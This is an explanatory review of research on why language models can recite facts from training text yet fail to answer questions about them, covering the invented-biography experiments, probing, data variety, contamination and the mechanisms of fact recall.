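# Facts that language models store but cannot state, and whether extracting them takes specific training

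## Storing, reciting and stating a fact

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn facts from the text they are trained on. Whatever they retain is stored in the numbers that govern their computations, not in a database. People usually find out what a model has stored by asking it questions. This method is not fully reliable, because a model can reproduce a sentence word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about the fact in it.

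For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a short biography for each. The biography of one of them, Anya Briar Forger, opens with her date of birth, October 2, 1996, and continues, "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." Four more sentences give her university, her major, her employer and the city where she worked. A model trained on this text can continue it from any point without a mistake. But the same model may name the wrong city when asked, "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Models usually did so when each person had only one biography.

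### What training on a sentence does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state h as softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. W and b are among the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when someone uses the model. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had between 124 million and 682 million weights.

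Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The model processes a large body of text, and each step adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In the experiments on factual knowledge, these are mostly questions with their answers.

Pretraining on Anya's biography raises the probability of "Princeton" given the biography up to the words "early years in". To answer the question, the model needs a high probability of "Princeton" given a question that contains her name and nothing else about her. Training on the biography directly raises only the first of these conditional probabilities. Any rise in the second is a by-product of how the weights have come to represent the sentence. Human readers who learn to complete the sentence can usually answer the question with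 little extra effort, which is probably why the gap seems odd.

Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states with a linear probe. They freeze the weights, feed in some text, record the hidden states and train a simple classifier to read a property from them, such as Anya's major from the hidden state at the end of her name. If the classifier works, the property is present in a form that is easy to read off, but the model may not use it when it answers. The classifier may also have learned the facts itself. Because of this risk, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) do not train their classifier on the fact under test. Their paper, *Inside-Out*, uses a linear classifier to judge from hidden states whether an answer is correct.

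### Recitation, extraction and recognition

A fact here is a link between a subject, a relation and an answer (for example, Anya Briar Forger, birth city, Princeton). A model can show such a link in several ways, and much of the confusion about what models "know" comes from treating these as one ability.

Recitation is reproducing a fact inside the text, or the kind of text, in which the model learned it. A model recites if it is given Anya's biography up to "early years in" and continues with "Princeton". Extraction is answering a question about a fact that appeared in training only in ordinary text, never as that question. A model has extracted the fact if it was trained on Anya's biography but on no questions about her, and it answers "Princeton" when asked for her birth city. Recognition is picking the right answer from a list that includes wrong ones, or ranking it against them, as when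 the model is given Princeton, Denver, Tampa and Boston as options.

Recall is a broader term than extraction. It covers any correct answer that a model produces from its weights, without documents or search, however the model learned the fact.

Current tests measure these abilities separately on real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, one of which is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each fact the model gets the source text cut off just before the answer, and also the same text with a question in place of the last sentence. It then gets four questions without the text, two in each direction (where did Oasis first play, and which band first played there), as well as multiple-choice versions. The model answers each item eight times, and the item's grade is the share of right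 answers:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if the grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that include the source text. They call it known only if the grade exceeds 0.5 on all four bare questions. They set a stricter test for knowledge because one successful reproduction is enough to show that the fact is in the weights, but a model that knows a fact should still answer correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes.

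"Encoded" in this sense means roughly "the model can recite it". Gekhman and colleagues instead score many candidate answers and count how often a correct one ranks above an incorrect one. A fact could pass one test and fail the other, so a claim that a model stores a fact means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

A language model can fail to recognize an answer it can recall, even though a multiple-choice question shows the answer and a blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes small models that answered questions correctly in free form, then failed the same questions when they were posed as multiple choice without worked examples. Rewording only the wrong options also lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by about 12 to 13 percent in models of one, three and eight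 billion parameters. The strongest models of the time were also sensitive to phrasing.

### Why a right answer is ambiguous

Suppose a chatbot correctly says that Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the model may have extracted this fact from a biography of Lincoln it was trained on, or it may be reciting the answer from a training example that contained the same question. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model extracted the fact or recited it.

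The second possibility is plausible, because web text contains many questions with answers. *WebFAQ 2.0* (Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues, 2026) collected 198 million question-answer pairs from "frequently asked questions" pages, and an automatic classifier labeled about a third of them as factoid questions, which ask for a short fact. Nearly 60 percent of the pairs concern travel and hospitality, so the collection probably contains little about Lincoln. But it covers only pages with one kind of markup and leaves out most quizzes, forums and study guides.

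Developers also add such material on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a training stage of about 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning. Synthetic question-answer text makes up 13.9 percent of that stage, including about three billion tokens of questions that another language model wrote about Wikipedia passages. If the finished model correctly answers a question about a fact in those passages, it is hard to say what that shows about extraction.

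*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) found that about 30 percent of test questions in standard question sets check only whether a model has memorized question-answer pairs from training. In that study, a model based on BART, an early text generator, had no access to documents and could not produce any answer it had not seen in training. A year later, *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) counted 609 correct answers from BART on one question set, 604 of which also occurred among the training answers. This does not prove that the questions were also in the training data, since many questions have the same answer. Still, 88.5 percent of all the answers BART gave on that set overlapped with the training answers, compared with 59.3 percent of the answers it should have given, so it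 repeated training answers more often than the test called for.

Deleting the known test questions from the training data and training again may not remove every version of them. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the data may still contain "Which city did Abraham Lincoln grow up in?", or a French version, or an ungrammatical one, which a filter that looks for matching strings will miss. There is good evidence that training on such versions raises test scores. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on reworded test questions reached the scores of GPT-4, then among the strongest models, on three benchmarks, including MMLU, a knowledge test in 57 subjects.

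Filters also catch few rewordings in practice. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for items with the same content as test items from two programming benchmarks. They then ran several developers' published filters on the resulting pairs, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent. This figure should not apply directly to factual questions, where a filter can at least match names.

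Even a perfect filter would need a rule for separating a quiz question about Lincoln's birthplace from an encyclopedia sentence about it. A filter strict enough to remove everything that resembles the question would start to remove the text the model was supposed to extract the answer from.

### Invented facts and held-out questions

Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this problem by writing the training data themselves. They pick each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently at random, and the employer determines the city of work. The training data includes all 100,000 biographies, but questions and answers about only half of the people. They test with the same six questions about the other half and count only exact matches as correct.

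If Anya belongs to the held-out half, the data contained no questions about her, so the model cannot have memorized a correct "Princeton, NJ" from one. Nor can it infer the city from her major or employer, which are unrelated to it. Guessing helps a little, mostly for the city of work, where always answering New York does fairly well because many employers have their headquarters there. If the model answers wrongly, the form of the question is probably not the reason, because the model has practiced the same six questions on 50,000 other people.

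This setup is controlled but artificial. The models are small and trained only on biographies of invented people, written in prose much more uniform than text on the web. The experiments can establish which kinds of training lead to extraction under these conditions, but we need separate evidence to know whether the same holds for a model trained on much of the internet.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests and the wording problem

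Before these controlled experiments, researchers mostly tested for facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced a test of this kind called LAMA. By their definition, a model knows that Dante was born in Florence if it correctly fills the gap in "Dante was born in ___". BERT-large, which was trained to fill in masked words rather than to predict the next one, did best on most of the test. On the largest part, which had 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each and one handwritten sentence per relation, it ranked the right word first in 32.3 percent of cases. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would already have scored 22.0 percent. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might merely have learned which words tend to occur together.

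They also noticed that other sentences for the same relation sometimes drew more accurate answers, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on the models' knowledge. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much higher the scores could go. Given "DirectX is developed by ___", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft, the right answer, second. Given "___ released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a sentence about athletes' positions raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points.

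Across the 41 relations, the smaller BERT model scored 31.1 percent with the handwritten sentences, 34.1 percent with the best single replacement for each relation, and 39.6 percent with a weighted combination of many sentences. Counting a fact as known if any of the sentences produced it gave 52.6 percent, but that figure must include some lucky guesses, because each extra sentence gives the model another try.

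A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the fact or the prompt may be bad. Researchers have since moved from fill-in-the-blank prompts to questions. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) notes that blanks can underestimate what today's standard models know, because these models predict from left to right and cannot use the words after a blank. Ordinary rewording also seems to matter less than it did for BERT. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the source text with natural rephrasings in 13 models and found no significant effect of phrasing. Gekhman and colleagues still distrust any single generated answer, since a model can produce a wrong answer even when it gives a correct one a higher overall probability. This can happen because models usually generate answers one token at a time, and the most likely answer may not start with the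 most likely first token.

### Three questions about training

Whether extraction takes specific training can be split into several issues, one of which is whether a model has to see questions at all during training. Tests of models trained on the web cannot settle this. Petroni and colleagues mention that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, answered 4.1 percent of a standard set of real search questions correctly without any fine-tuning on question-answer examples. But the web pages it was trained on surely contained questions of some kind.

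The timing of the questions may also matter. A developer can mix them with the texts from the start (mixed training) or add them only after the model has learned the texts (two-stage training). Even with the same examples, the two methods may produce models that differ in whether they can use a fact to answer a question.

Fine-tuning a model on questions about some facts may or may not help it state others. If questions about 50,000 other people also let the model state Anya's birth city, then fine-tuning teaches a general way to retrieve stored facts. If not, every fact needs its own question in training, and fine-tuning on questions is just another way of storing facts.

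## Models that recite biographies but cannot answer questions about them

Allen-Zhu and Li assembled their 100,000 biographies from templates. They drew first, middle and last names from pools of 400, 400 and 1,000 English names and threw out duplicates. Birth dates run from 1900 to 2099, and the other attributes come from lists of 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. Each of the six sentences in a biography had about 50 possible templates, so one person "was born on" a date while another "has his annual celebration on" it. A biography is about 73 tokens long.

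In the basic version of the dataset, each person has one biography, and its six sentences always come in the same order, with the birth date first. The full name appears only at the beginning, and after that the biography uses "he", "she" or "they".

Template text is very regular, so Allen-Zhu and Li also used Llama, an open model from Meta, to write biographies of about 50 words from the same attributes. These read more like text on the web. Nicole Kevin Pratt's attributes include a management degree and a job at Procter & Gamble in Cincinnati, and Llama added a husband, three children and a series of promotions. When a biography left out any of the six attributes, they sampled again until all six were there.

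The models started from random weights, so they learned everything, including English, from the experiment's training data. Most used GPT-2's architecture, and a scaled-down version of Llama's gave similar results.

### Biographies first, questions later

In two-stage training, Allen-Zhu and Li first trained a model with 124 million weights on the basic biographies, with no questions, for about 540 passes. By the end it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 percent of the time. They then fine-tuned it on the six questions about 50,000 of the people, and it could learn those answers almost perfectly. When tested on the same six questions about the other 50,000 people, it answered an average of 9.7 percent correctly, although it could recite their biographies just as well.

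The accuracy given in the study's abstract is 0 percent. Most of the discrepancy comes from birth dates, 33 percent of which the model got right. Its accuracy on the other five attributes must have averaged about 5 percent, and a model can score 13.7 percent on the city of work by always answering New York. "Nearly zero" is therefore a fair description for most attributes, but not for birth dates.

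The birth date differs from the other attributes because it always comes right after the name. During pretraining, the model had to predict it from little more than the name, which is also all that a question provides. Every other attribute came after at least one other fact about the person, which the model could use as a cue. A question that asks only for Anya Briar Forger's employer lacks those cues. Allen-Zhu and Li found support for this explanation in the models' hidden states.

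They tried to fix the failure in several ways, such as making the model larger and training it longer. A model with 682 million weights, almost 7,000 for every person in the data, still failed on questions about the held-out people after 1,350 training passes over the biographies.

A lack of storage space was never a likely cause. In a later paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. The information in one person's five independent attributes is

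log₂(200 × 12 × 28) + log₂ 200 + log₂ 300 + log₂ 100 + log₂ 263 ≈ 47 bits

where the first term is the birth date (200 years, 12 months and 28 possible days). The city of work adds nothing, because the employer determines it. For 100,000 people this comes to about 4.7 million bits, and at two bits per weight even the smallest model has room for about 248 million.

Another possibility was that the fine-tuning itself did the damage. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so it might overwrite what the model had learned from the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li tried six combinations of settings for it and reported the best result. They also tried low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to some of them. A weight matrix W becomes

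W′ = W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices whose product has a low rank r, so that there are few new numbers to learn. They varied r from 2 to 32 in the parts of the model that control which earlier tokens it draws on, and up to 128 in the part that turns tokens into numbers. Low-rank fine-tuning did slightly better than full fine-tuning, but it didn't solve the problem. If overwriting were the main cause, it should have helped much more.

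Training on questions is therefore not enough for extraction. The models were fine-tuned on 300,000 questions with answers, which gave them ample opportunity to learn what a question about a birth city means. Except for birth dates, though, what they learned about those 50,000 people hardly helped them answer questions about anyone else.

### Questions mixed in from the start

Under mixed training, accuracy on the held-out people was 86.6 percent with one basic biography per person and 77.7 percent with one Llama-written biography per person. A model can apparently learn an extractable fact from a single biography in a single wording, provided it is also learning to answer questions at the time.

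However, questions made up 80 percent of the tokens in the main experiments, and accuracy fell when Allen-Zhu and Li lowered that share, especially for biographies without much variety. By comparison, they mention that only 2 percent of Llama's training tokens came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. We can't conclude from the 86.6 percent result that the much smaller share of questions in ordinary web text would do the same for facts that appear only once.

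Allen-Zhu and Li are also ambivalent about the method. They compare it to studying past exam questions to pass a test, because the model learned the answers to the practice questions before it memorized the biographies.

### Several biographies per person

The other remedy is to change the biographies and still leave the questions until the end. Anya might have a second biography, in which she "came into this world" on her birth date and "originated from" Princeton. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and sentence order separately, pretrained a new model on each version, and fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people as before.

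| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Every model was trained for the same number of steps, so the improvement can't come from extra training. With five biographies per person, each biography appeared about 108 times during training, compared with 540 times when each person had one.

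Shuffling the sentences when each person had only one biography made the facts harder to extract. Allen-Zhu and Li report this without explaining it. A fairly simple explanation is that the model still sees only one text per person, so it can still rely on whatever facts come earlier in that text. The birth date also no longer comes first for about five people in six, so it loses the position that had made it the easiest attribute to extract.

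Shuffling the sentences of one wording five times did much better than writing five wordings in the same order. This is more surprising, since people who want to vary a text usually start with the words. With a fixed order, the university always comes before the major and the employer always comes before the city of work, however the sentences are phrased. The city of work was the hardest attribute to extract throughout the template experiments. Since the employer determines the city, the model can learn to associate the city with Meta Platforms instead of with Anya.

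Replacing the pronouns with the full name also raised accuracy, and adding French translations brought it to about 40 percent. Some of the benefit may not depend on new ways of expressing a fact. For *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), researchers trained Qwen 2, an open model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion weights, on a set of biographies and changed only the formatting. They wrapped the text, padded it on the left, or inserted spaces at random. All three changes together raised the share of exactly correct answers from 7.1 percent to 24.3 percent, which is still a poor score.

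Questions don't need to come early if the text is varied enough. A model that saw five varied biographies of each person and no questions until fine-tuning reached 96.6 percent accuracy, compared with 86.6 percent for a model that saw one biography of each person and questions from the start. Variety made much less difference under mixed training, where accuracy was already high.

Every model practiced on questions about 50,000 people at some stage, so these experiments don't test whether a model needs practice questions. It would hardly be fair to test a model that had never seen a question. The two-stage results do show that the practice questions can be about people other than those in the test.

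### One biography each, among people with five

Rewriting every document in a training set would be expensive, and the people with many biographies on the web are mostly famous. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added another 100,000 invented people, called celebrities, each with five varied and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000 people kept one shuffled biography each, the condition that had produced 4.4 percent. After pretraining the model on both groups, they trained it to answer questions about celebrities only.

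The model's accuracy on the original group was 86.8 percent, even though that group's biographies had not changed and the model had never seen a question about anyone in it. With Llama-written biographies, adding celebrities raised accuracy on the original group from 10.0 to 76.3 percent.

Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned a model on questions about half of the original group instead of the celebrities, and it made little difference. The celebrities' biographies must therefore have changed how the model learned everyone else's during pretraining.

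General text did not have this effect. In another run, half of the training text came from a 16-gigabyte collection of Wikipedia articles and books, and the other half was Llama-written biographies with no celebrities. The model's English improved, but it still struggled with questions about the biographies. The celebrity biographies also helped less when they were shuffled and the other group's were in the standard order, or when only the other group's repeated the full name in every sentence. With Llama-written biographies that used full names throughout for both groups, accuracy reached 82.2 percent.

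A fact can be extractable even if it appears in only one wording in the training data, as long as the data also contains many similar texts with varied wording. Allen-Zhu and Li think the same thing happens in models trained on real data. It seems plausible that a minor chemist's only online biography becomes more usable because the web has many biographies of famous chemists. A fact that appears once in an unusual kind of document would presumably benefit less. The experiment's proportions also favored this effect, since celebrities made up half of the people and five sixths of the biographies.

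### Models that fill in masked words

GPT-2 and Llama predict each token from the ones before it, which may be why a fixed sentence order hurts them so much. BERT, the model used in many of the early fill-in-the-blank tests, can use the words on both sides of a gap. To test whether this solves the problem, Allen-Zhu and Li changed their GPT-2 model so that every token could draw on every other token. They then trained it the way BERT was trained, by selecting 15 percent of the words, hiding most of them, and having the model restore the originals. They gave this model almost twice as many training steps as the ordinary one. In the test, they followed each question with one mask for each token in the answer, which revealed the answer's length, a hint that a normal question doesn't give.

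The model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes. Neither more varied biographies nor mixed training fixed this, although mixed training did slightly better than two-stage training.

This happens because the model learns to guess a hidden word from the clues that best predict it. If the text reads "Bellevue, WA" and the mask covers "Bellevue", "WA" is an excellent clue, so the model learns to connect the city with the state and gets little training in connecting either with the person. The month, day and year of a birth date don't help predict one another, and many majors are a single word, so in those cases the name is the best clue. Petroni and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test asked BERT only for single words, so its scores are little help in judging whether a model of this type could produce a longer answer, such as the name of a university.

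### Larger models and real documents

All of these results come from small models and invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with 20 million people and models of up to one billion weights, but the text was still invented. Since 2025, several groups have run related experiments on models already trained on the web.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct replication in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*. They took three open models from the Llama, Pythia and Qwen families, each with about three to four billion weights, and taught them one biography each of 10,000 invented people, with the sentences in a fixed order. The training included practice questions about half of the people. On questions about the other half, mixed training beat two-stage training by more than 38 percentage points, although both methods taught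 the models to reproduce the biographies and answer the practice questions. The gap in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment was 77 points, but the two figures are hard to compare because the experiments differed in many other ways. Still, a model that has read about millions of real people can evidently fail in the same way when it learns about new ones.

More repetition doesn't seem to help larger models either. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a four-billion-weight Qwen model repeatedly on the same statement. Increasing the training from 24 to 192 steps did not improve the model's answers to questions that required it to apply the fact or combine it with another. Training for 192 steps on 24 different prompts, which restated the fact or asked for it, narrowed the accuracy gap to 5.4 percentage points. The test of longer training was a single run, and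 because some of the varied prompts asked for the fact, it's unclear whether variety or practice with questions narrowed the gap.

Real documents are a harder test, since a Wikipedia article contains far more than six facts. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) used 3,449 questions with Wikipedia sources from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI collected because models found them difficult. They trained the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on the source articles in different forms. The model answered 7.4 percent of the questions correctly before this training and 15.9 percent after repeated training on the original articles. It answered 25.7 percent correctly after training on paraphrases, and 47.9 percent after training on questions and answers that a model had written about the articles.

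A method called Active Reading worked best. A model first proposes ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline or linking them to facts it has already learned, and then writes the resulting study texts. Training on these texts gave scores of 63 to 66 percent, about as good as giving a model without this training the right article to read while answering (65.9 percent). Each type of generated text came to about four billion words, so volume doesn't explain the differences.

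These results support the importance of variety, but they also show that ordinary paraphrasing can fall far short. It added about 10 points over repetition here, whereas varied and shuffled biographies had added 87. Lin and colleagues found that the benefit of paraphrasing leveled off quickly as they generated more text, and they suspect that a model can paraphrase one document in only a limited number of ways. Paraphrases may also keep the facts in much the same order, which was the more damaging kind of sameness in the biographies.

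On a second test, which asked for information from companies' financial reports, questions had no such advantage over paraphrases. Paraphrases gave 43.9 percent and questions 44.2, compared with 18.4 for repetition and 61 to 66 for the study texts. One of the strategies the model can choose in Active Reading is quizzing itself on the document, so the method is not a clean case of learning from varied text without questions.

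Allen-Zhu and Li advised developers to rewrite rare but important texts before pretraining, which a small model can do even if it has not stored the facts itself. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tested rewriting on an early version of its trillion-weight model and reported the results in *Kimi K2* (2025). The model answered 23.8 percent of SimpleQA correctly after ten passes over original Wikipedia text, 27.4 percent after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions.

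An improvement of five points is useful to a developer but small compared with the jump from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. However, the starting points are very different. Many facts in Wikipedia also appear elsewhere on the web in other words, and a model trained on general text has seen many varied articles about similar subjects. If the celebrity effect holds at this scale, the model should already have much of the benefit of variety before any text is rewritten.

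One result goes against the idea that a fact needs varied text or early questions. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models memorize 100 invented facts for each of five relations. The training text for the fact that Cody Ross is the mother of Gene Finley was only the two names with a meaningless symbol between them, repeated 20 times in the same form. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for one pass on 50 facts per relation, using one ordinary wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on facts left out of fine-tuning was 76 percent, compared with an average of 36 percent before it. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion weights, also improved substantially.

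More memorization made the second stage work better. On facts about book authors, accuracy on the fine-tuned wording was 38 percent after three passes in the first stage and 100 percent after 20. After 20 passes, fine-tuning on one fact in one wording, repeated eight times, was enough for the model to answer correctly for all the authors in that wording and for 76 percent of them in other wordings.

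This is two-stage training on text with no variety, and it works, probably because Wu and colleagues put only the symbol between the name and the answer, so the model had no other facts to use as cues. In the basic biographies, only the birth date was in a similar position, and it was also the only attribute the model could answer questions about moderately well. Position is probably not the whole explanation, because 33 percent is still far below what Wu and colleagues achieved. Their models had only a few hundred facts to learn and could already handle ordinary questions, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had to learn 100,000 exact dates and had not been trained on questions before fine-tuning.

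## Whether a fact is tied to the name or to the surrounding text

In the basic version of Anya Briar Forger's biography, her employer comes fifth. By the time the model has to predict "Meta Platforms", it has processed her name, birth date, birth city, university and major, along with the wording of the sentences. The training loss at that point is

−log p("Meta" | name, date, city, university, major, wording)

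This loss falls whenever "Meta" becomes more probable, whichever part of the earlier text the model relies on. A model can bring the loss close to zero by linking the employer either to the name or to the birth date and city. Only the link to the name helps the model answer a question about her employer.

### A date and a city identify almost everyone

There are 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible birth dates in the dataset. With 100,000 people, each date belongs to about one and a half people on average, so a date is usually not enough to identify someone. Adding one of 200 birth cities gives

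67,200 × 200 = 13,440,000

possible pairs. The expected number of other people with Anya's date and city is 99,999 / 13,440,000, or about 0.007, which means that more than 99 percent of people have a pair nobody else has. If we add the university and the major, there is only about a 1 percent chance that any two people in the whole dataset match on all four.

The model could therefore recite almost every employer correctly without using the name. The name also isn't obviously an easier clue than the date and city. About 100 people share each surname, so the model has to combine several words to identify a person by name, just as it has to combine the date and the city. The name is also farther back in the text.

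Shuffling removes the shortcut because the facts that come before the employer differ from one biography to the next, leaving the name as the only clue that is always there. In a random order, the employer comes first one time in six, so with five shuffled biographies about 60 percent of people (1 − (5/6)⁵) have at least one in which the employer directly follows the name.

Even when the name is the most useful clue, a model needs time to start using it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on similar biographies, but with shuffled sentences, fresh wording and the full name in every sentence. The models soon learned how common each answer was overall, then stopped improving for a while before they learned facts about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

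Zucchet and colleagues explain the plateau by how corrections travel through the model. All the models discussed here are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. When the model predicts the wrong employer, the correction flows back along the same connections. If the model attends mostly to other words, most of the correction goes to those words and little reaches the name.

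To test this, they trained a new model from scratch, replacing its attention patterns with ones saved from an earlier run. With patterns saved after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau. With patterns from the first 500 to 1,000 steps, it learned more slowly than with those of an untrained model, probably because models at that stage attend to the words that show which kind of answer comes next. They did not test biographies in a fixed order, but the same reasoning suggests why those are a problem: if the other facts already predict the employer, little error is left to train the model to attend to the name.

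### How early in a biography the employer is readable

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for these links in the hidden states of their pretrained models. In their first method, position-based probing, they ran biographies through a model and recorded the last layer's hidden state just before each of the six attributes. They then trained linear classifiers to predict, from each hidden state, the attributes that came after it. They kept the model frozen except for a small correction to its embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. They trained the classifiers on only half of the people, so the classifiers could not memorize the facts about the other half.

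The first place comes after words such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on". If a classifier can name her employer there, the model must have linked the employer to her name, because the text hasn't given any other fact about her. With one biography per person in the standard order, the classifiers could not do this:

| Place in the biography | Employer | City of work |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the birth city | 1.2% | 15.4% |
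| Just before the university | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Just before the major | 2.4% | 13.0% |
| Just before the employer | 99.5% | 69.1% |
| Just before the city of work | – | 100% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 1.5% | 14.8% |

These figures are for the first token of each answer. The employer can be read out no better than by guessing until the model has processed the birth date, birth city, university, major and the opening of the employer sentence. After that, it can be read out almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic" because the model has in effect learned that someone born on October 2, 1996, who went to MIT, works for Meta.

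With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, each of the six attributes was readable at the first place for at least 99.8 percent of people. For the employer, shuffling the sentences had a much larger effect than varying the wording. The employer was readable at the first place for 97 percent of people with one wording in five shuffled orders, but for only 5.5 percent with five wordings in the standard order. Repeating the full name in every sentence of a single biography raised the figure to between 52 and 56 percent at the places before the employer sentence.

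One shuffled biography per person gave a more puzzling result. The classifier could read the employer at the first place for 21.4 percent of people, but for about one person in six the employer was also the next fact in the text. If the classifier was right about nearly all of those people, as it was in the standard order, it was right about only some 6 percent of the others. The model answered only 4.4 percent of questions correctly, so even having the employer first doesn't seem to have helped much. At the first place in such a biography, though, the model had processed "Anya Briar Forger had a professional role at", not just her name, and with only one biography of her, the training text never joined her name and her employer with any other words.

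### Feeding in the name alone

Allen-Zhu and Li recognized that a model might store a fact partly in such phrases. For their second method, query-based probing, they removed the biography and gave the model only a person's full name between a start token and an end token. They then used a linear classifier to predict each of the six attributes from the last hidden state at the end token. They again froze everything except the embedding layer, to which they applied a somewhat larger correction than before.

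The classifier's accuracy closely tracked the fine-tuned models' accuracy on questions about held-out people. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer when the classifier could predict the attribute from the name alone, and mostly failed otherwise. The same was true of the BERT-like model. Adding the celebrities to the training data also let the classifier predict the other people's attributes from their names.

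The layers that process the name were frozen in these tests, so fine-tuning can't have caused the failure. The link from the name to the fact was already missing, or at least not linearly readable, when pretraining ended. A linear classifier could miss a fact stored in a more complicated form, so for the position-based method Allen-Zhu and Li also trained small corrections inside the model's layers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A larger change might still have uncovered the fact, but fine-tuning on questions changed much more of the model and didn't uncover it either.

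### Facts that always come in the same order

The order of facts in real texts is partly fixed. An obituary may start with almost any fact about a person, but it will usually name their university before the subject they studied. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li made a version of the dataset with three pairs of sentences. The birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work, while the order of the pairs and the wording varied. They then measured how the readability of each attribute depended on which of the other five the model had already processed.

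The second attribute in each pair became much easier to read once the first had appeared. Using five biographies per person weakened this dependence but did not remove it. The most informative pair is birth date and birth city, because the two are unrelated. The model had learned which city followed which date for particular people because the date always came first.

The city of work depends on the employer, so the model needs at most 263 links from companies to cities instead of 100,000 links from names. The table above shows signs of this, as the city's readability rises from 13.0 to 69.1 percent just before the employer, when the model is ready to predict "Meta" but has not yet processed it.

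A model that stores both Anya's employer and the employer's city could in principle combine the two facts to answer which city she worked in, but it has to combine them before it produces the first word of the answer.

### Recall in models trained on web text

Models trained on the web seem to gather facts at the name. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J, an open model with six billion. They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They disabled parts of the computation and measured how much less probable the answer became.

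According to their account, recall takes three steps:

1. The early layers gather information about the subject at the last token of its name, which is the only part of the name that can draw on all the others.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model will produce its answer.
3. Attention in the upper layers reads the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state.

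The first step was to translate the hidden state at the end of the name into its 50 most strongly associated tokens. In the higher layers, close to half of these tokens also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Joe Montana, they included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The related words came mainly from the feed-forward sublayers, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Disabling the early ones cut the share of related words by about 88 percent, whereas disabling attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

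To test the other steps, the researchers blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to earlier words. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers made the right answer up to 60 percent less probable. Blocking the other words reduced its probability by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in somewhat earlier layers. Before attention extracted the answer from the subject's hidden state, it ranked about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens and was usually not the most prominent.

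This explains why a question can fail in the biography experiments. If pretraining has tied Anya's employer to her birth date and city, her name brings up nothing about the employer for the later layers to use. But Geva and colleagues chose only prompts that the models answered correctly, so they studied only successful recall and did not show that models fail questions about web facts for this reason.

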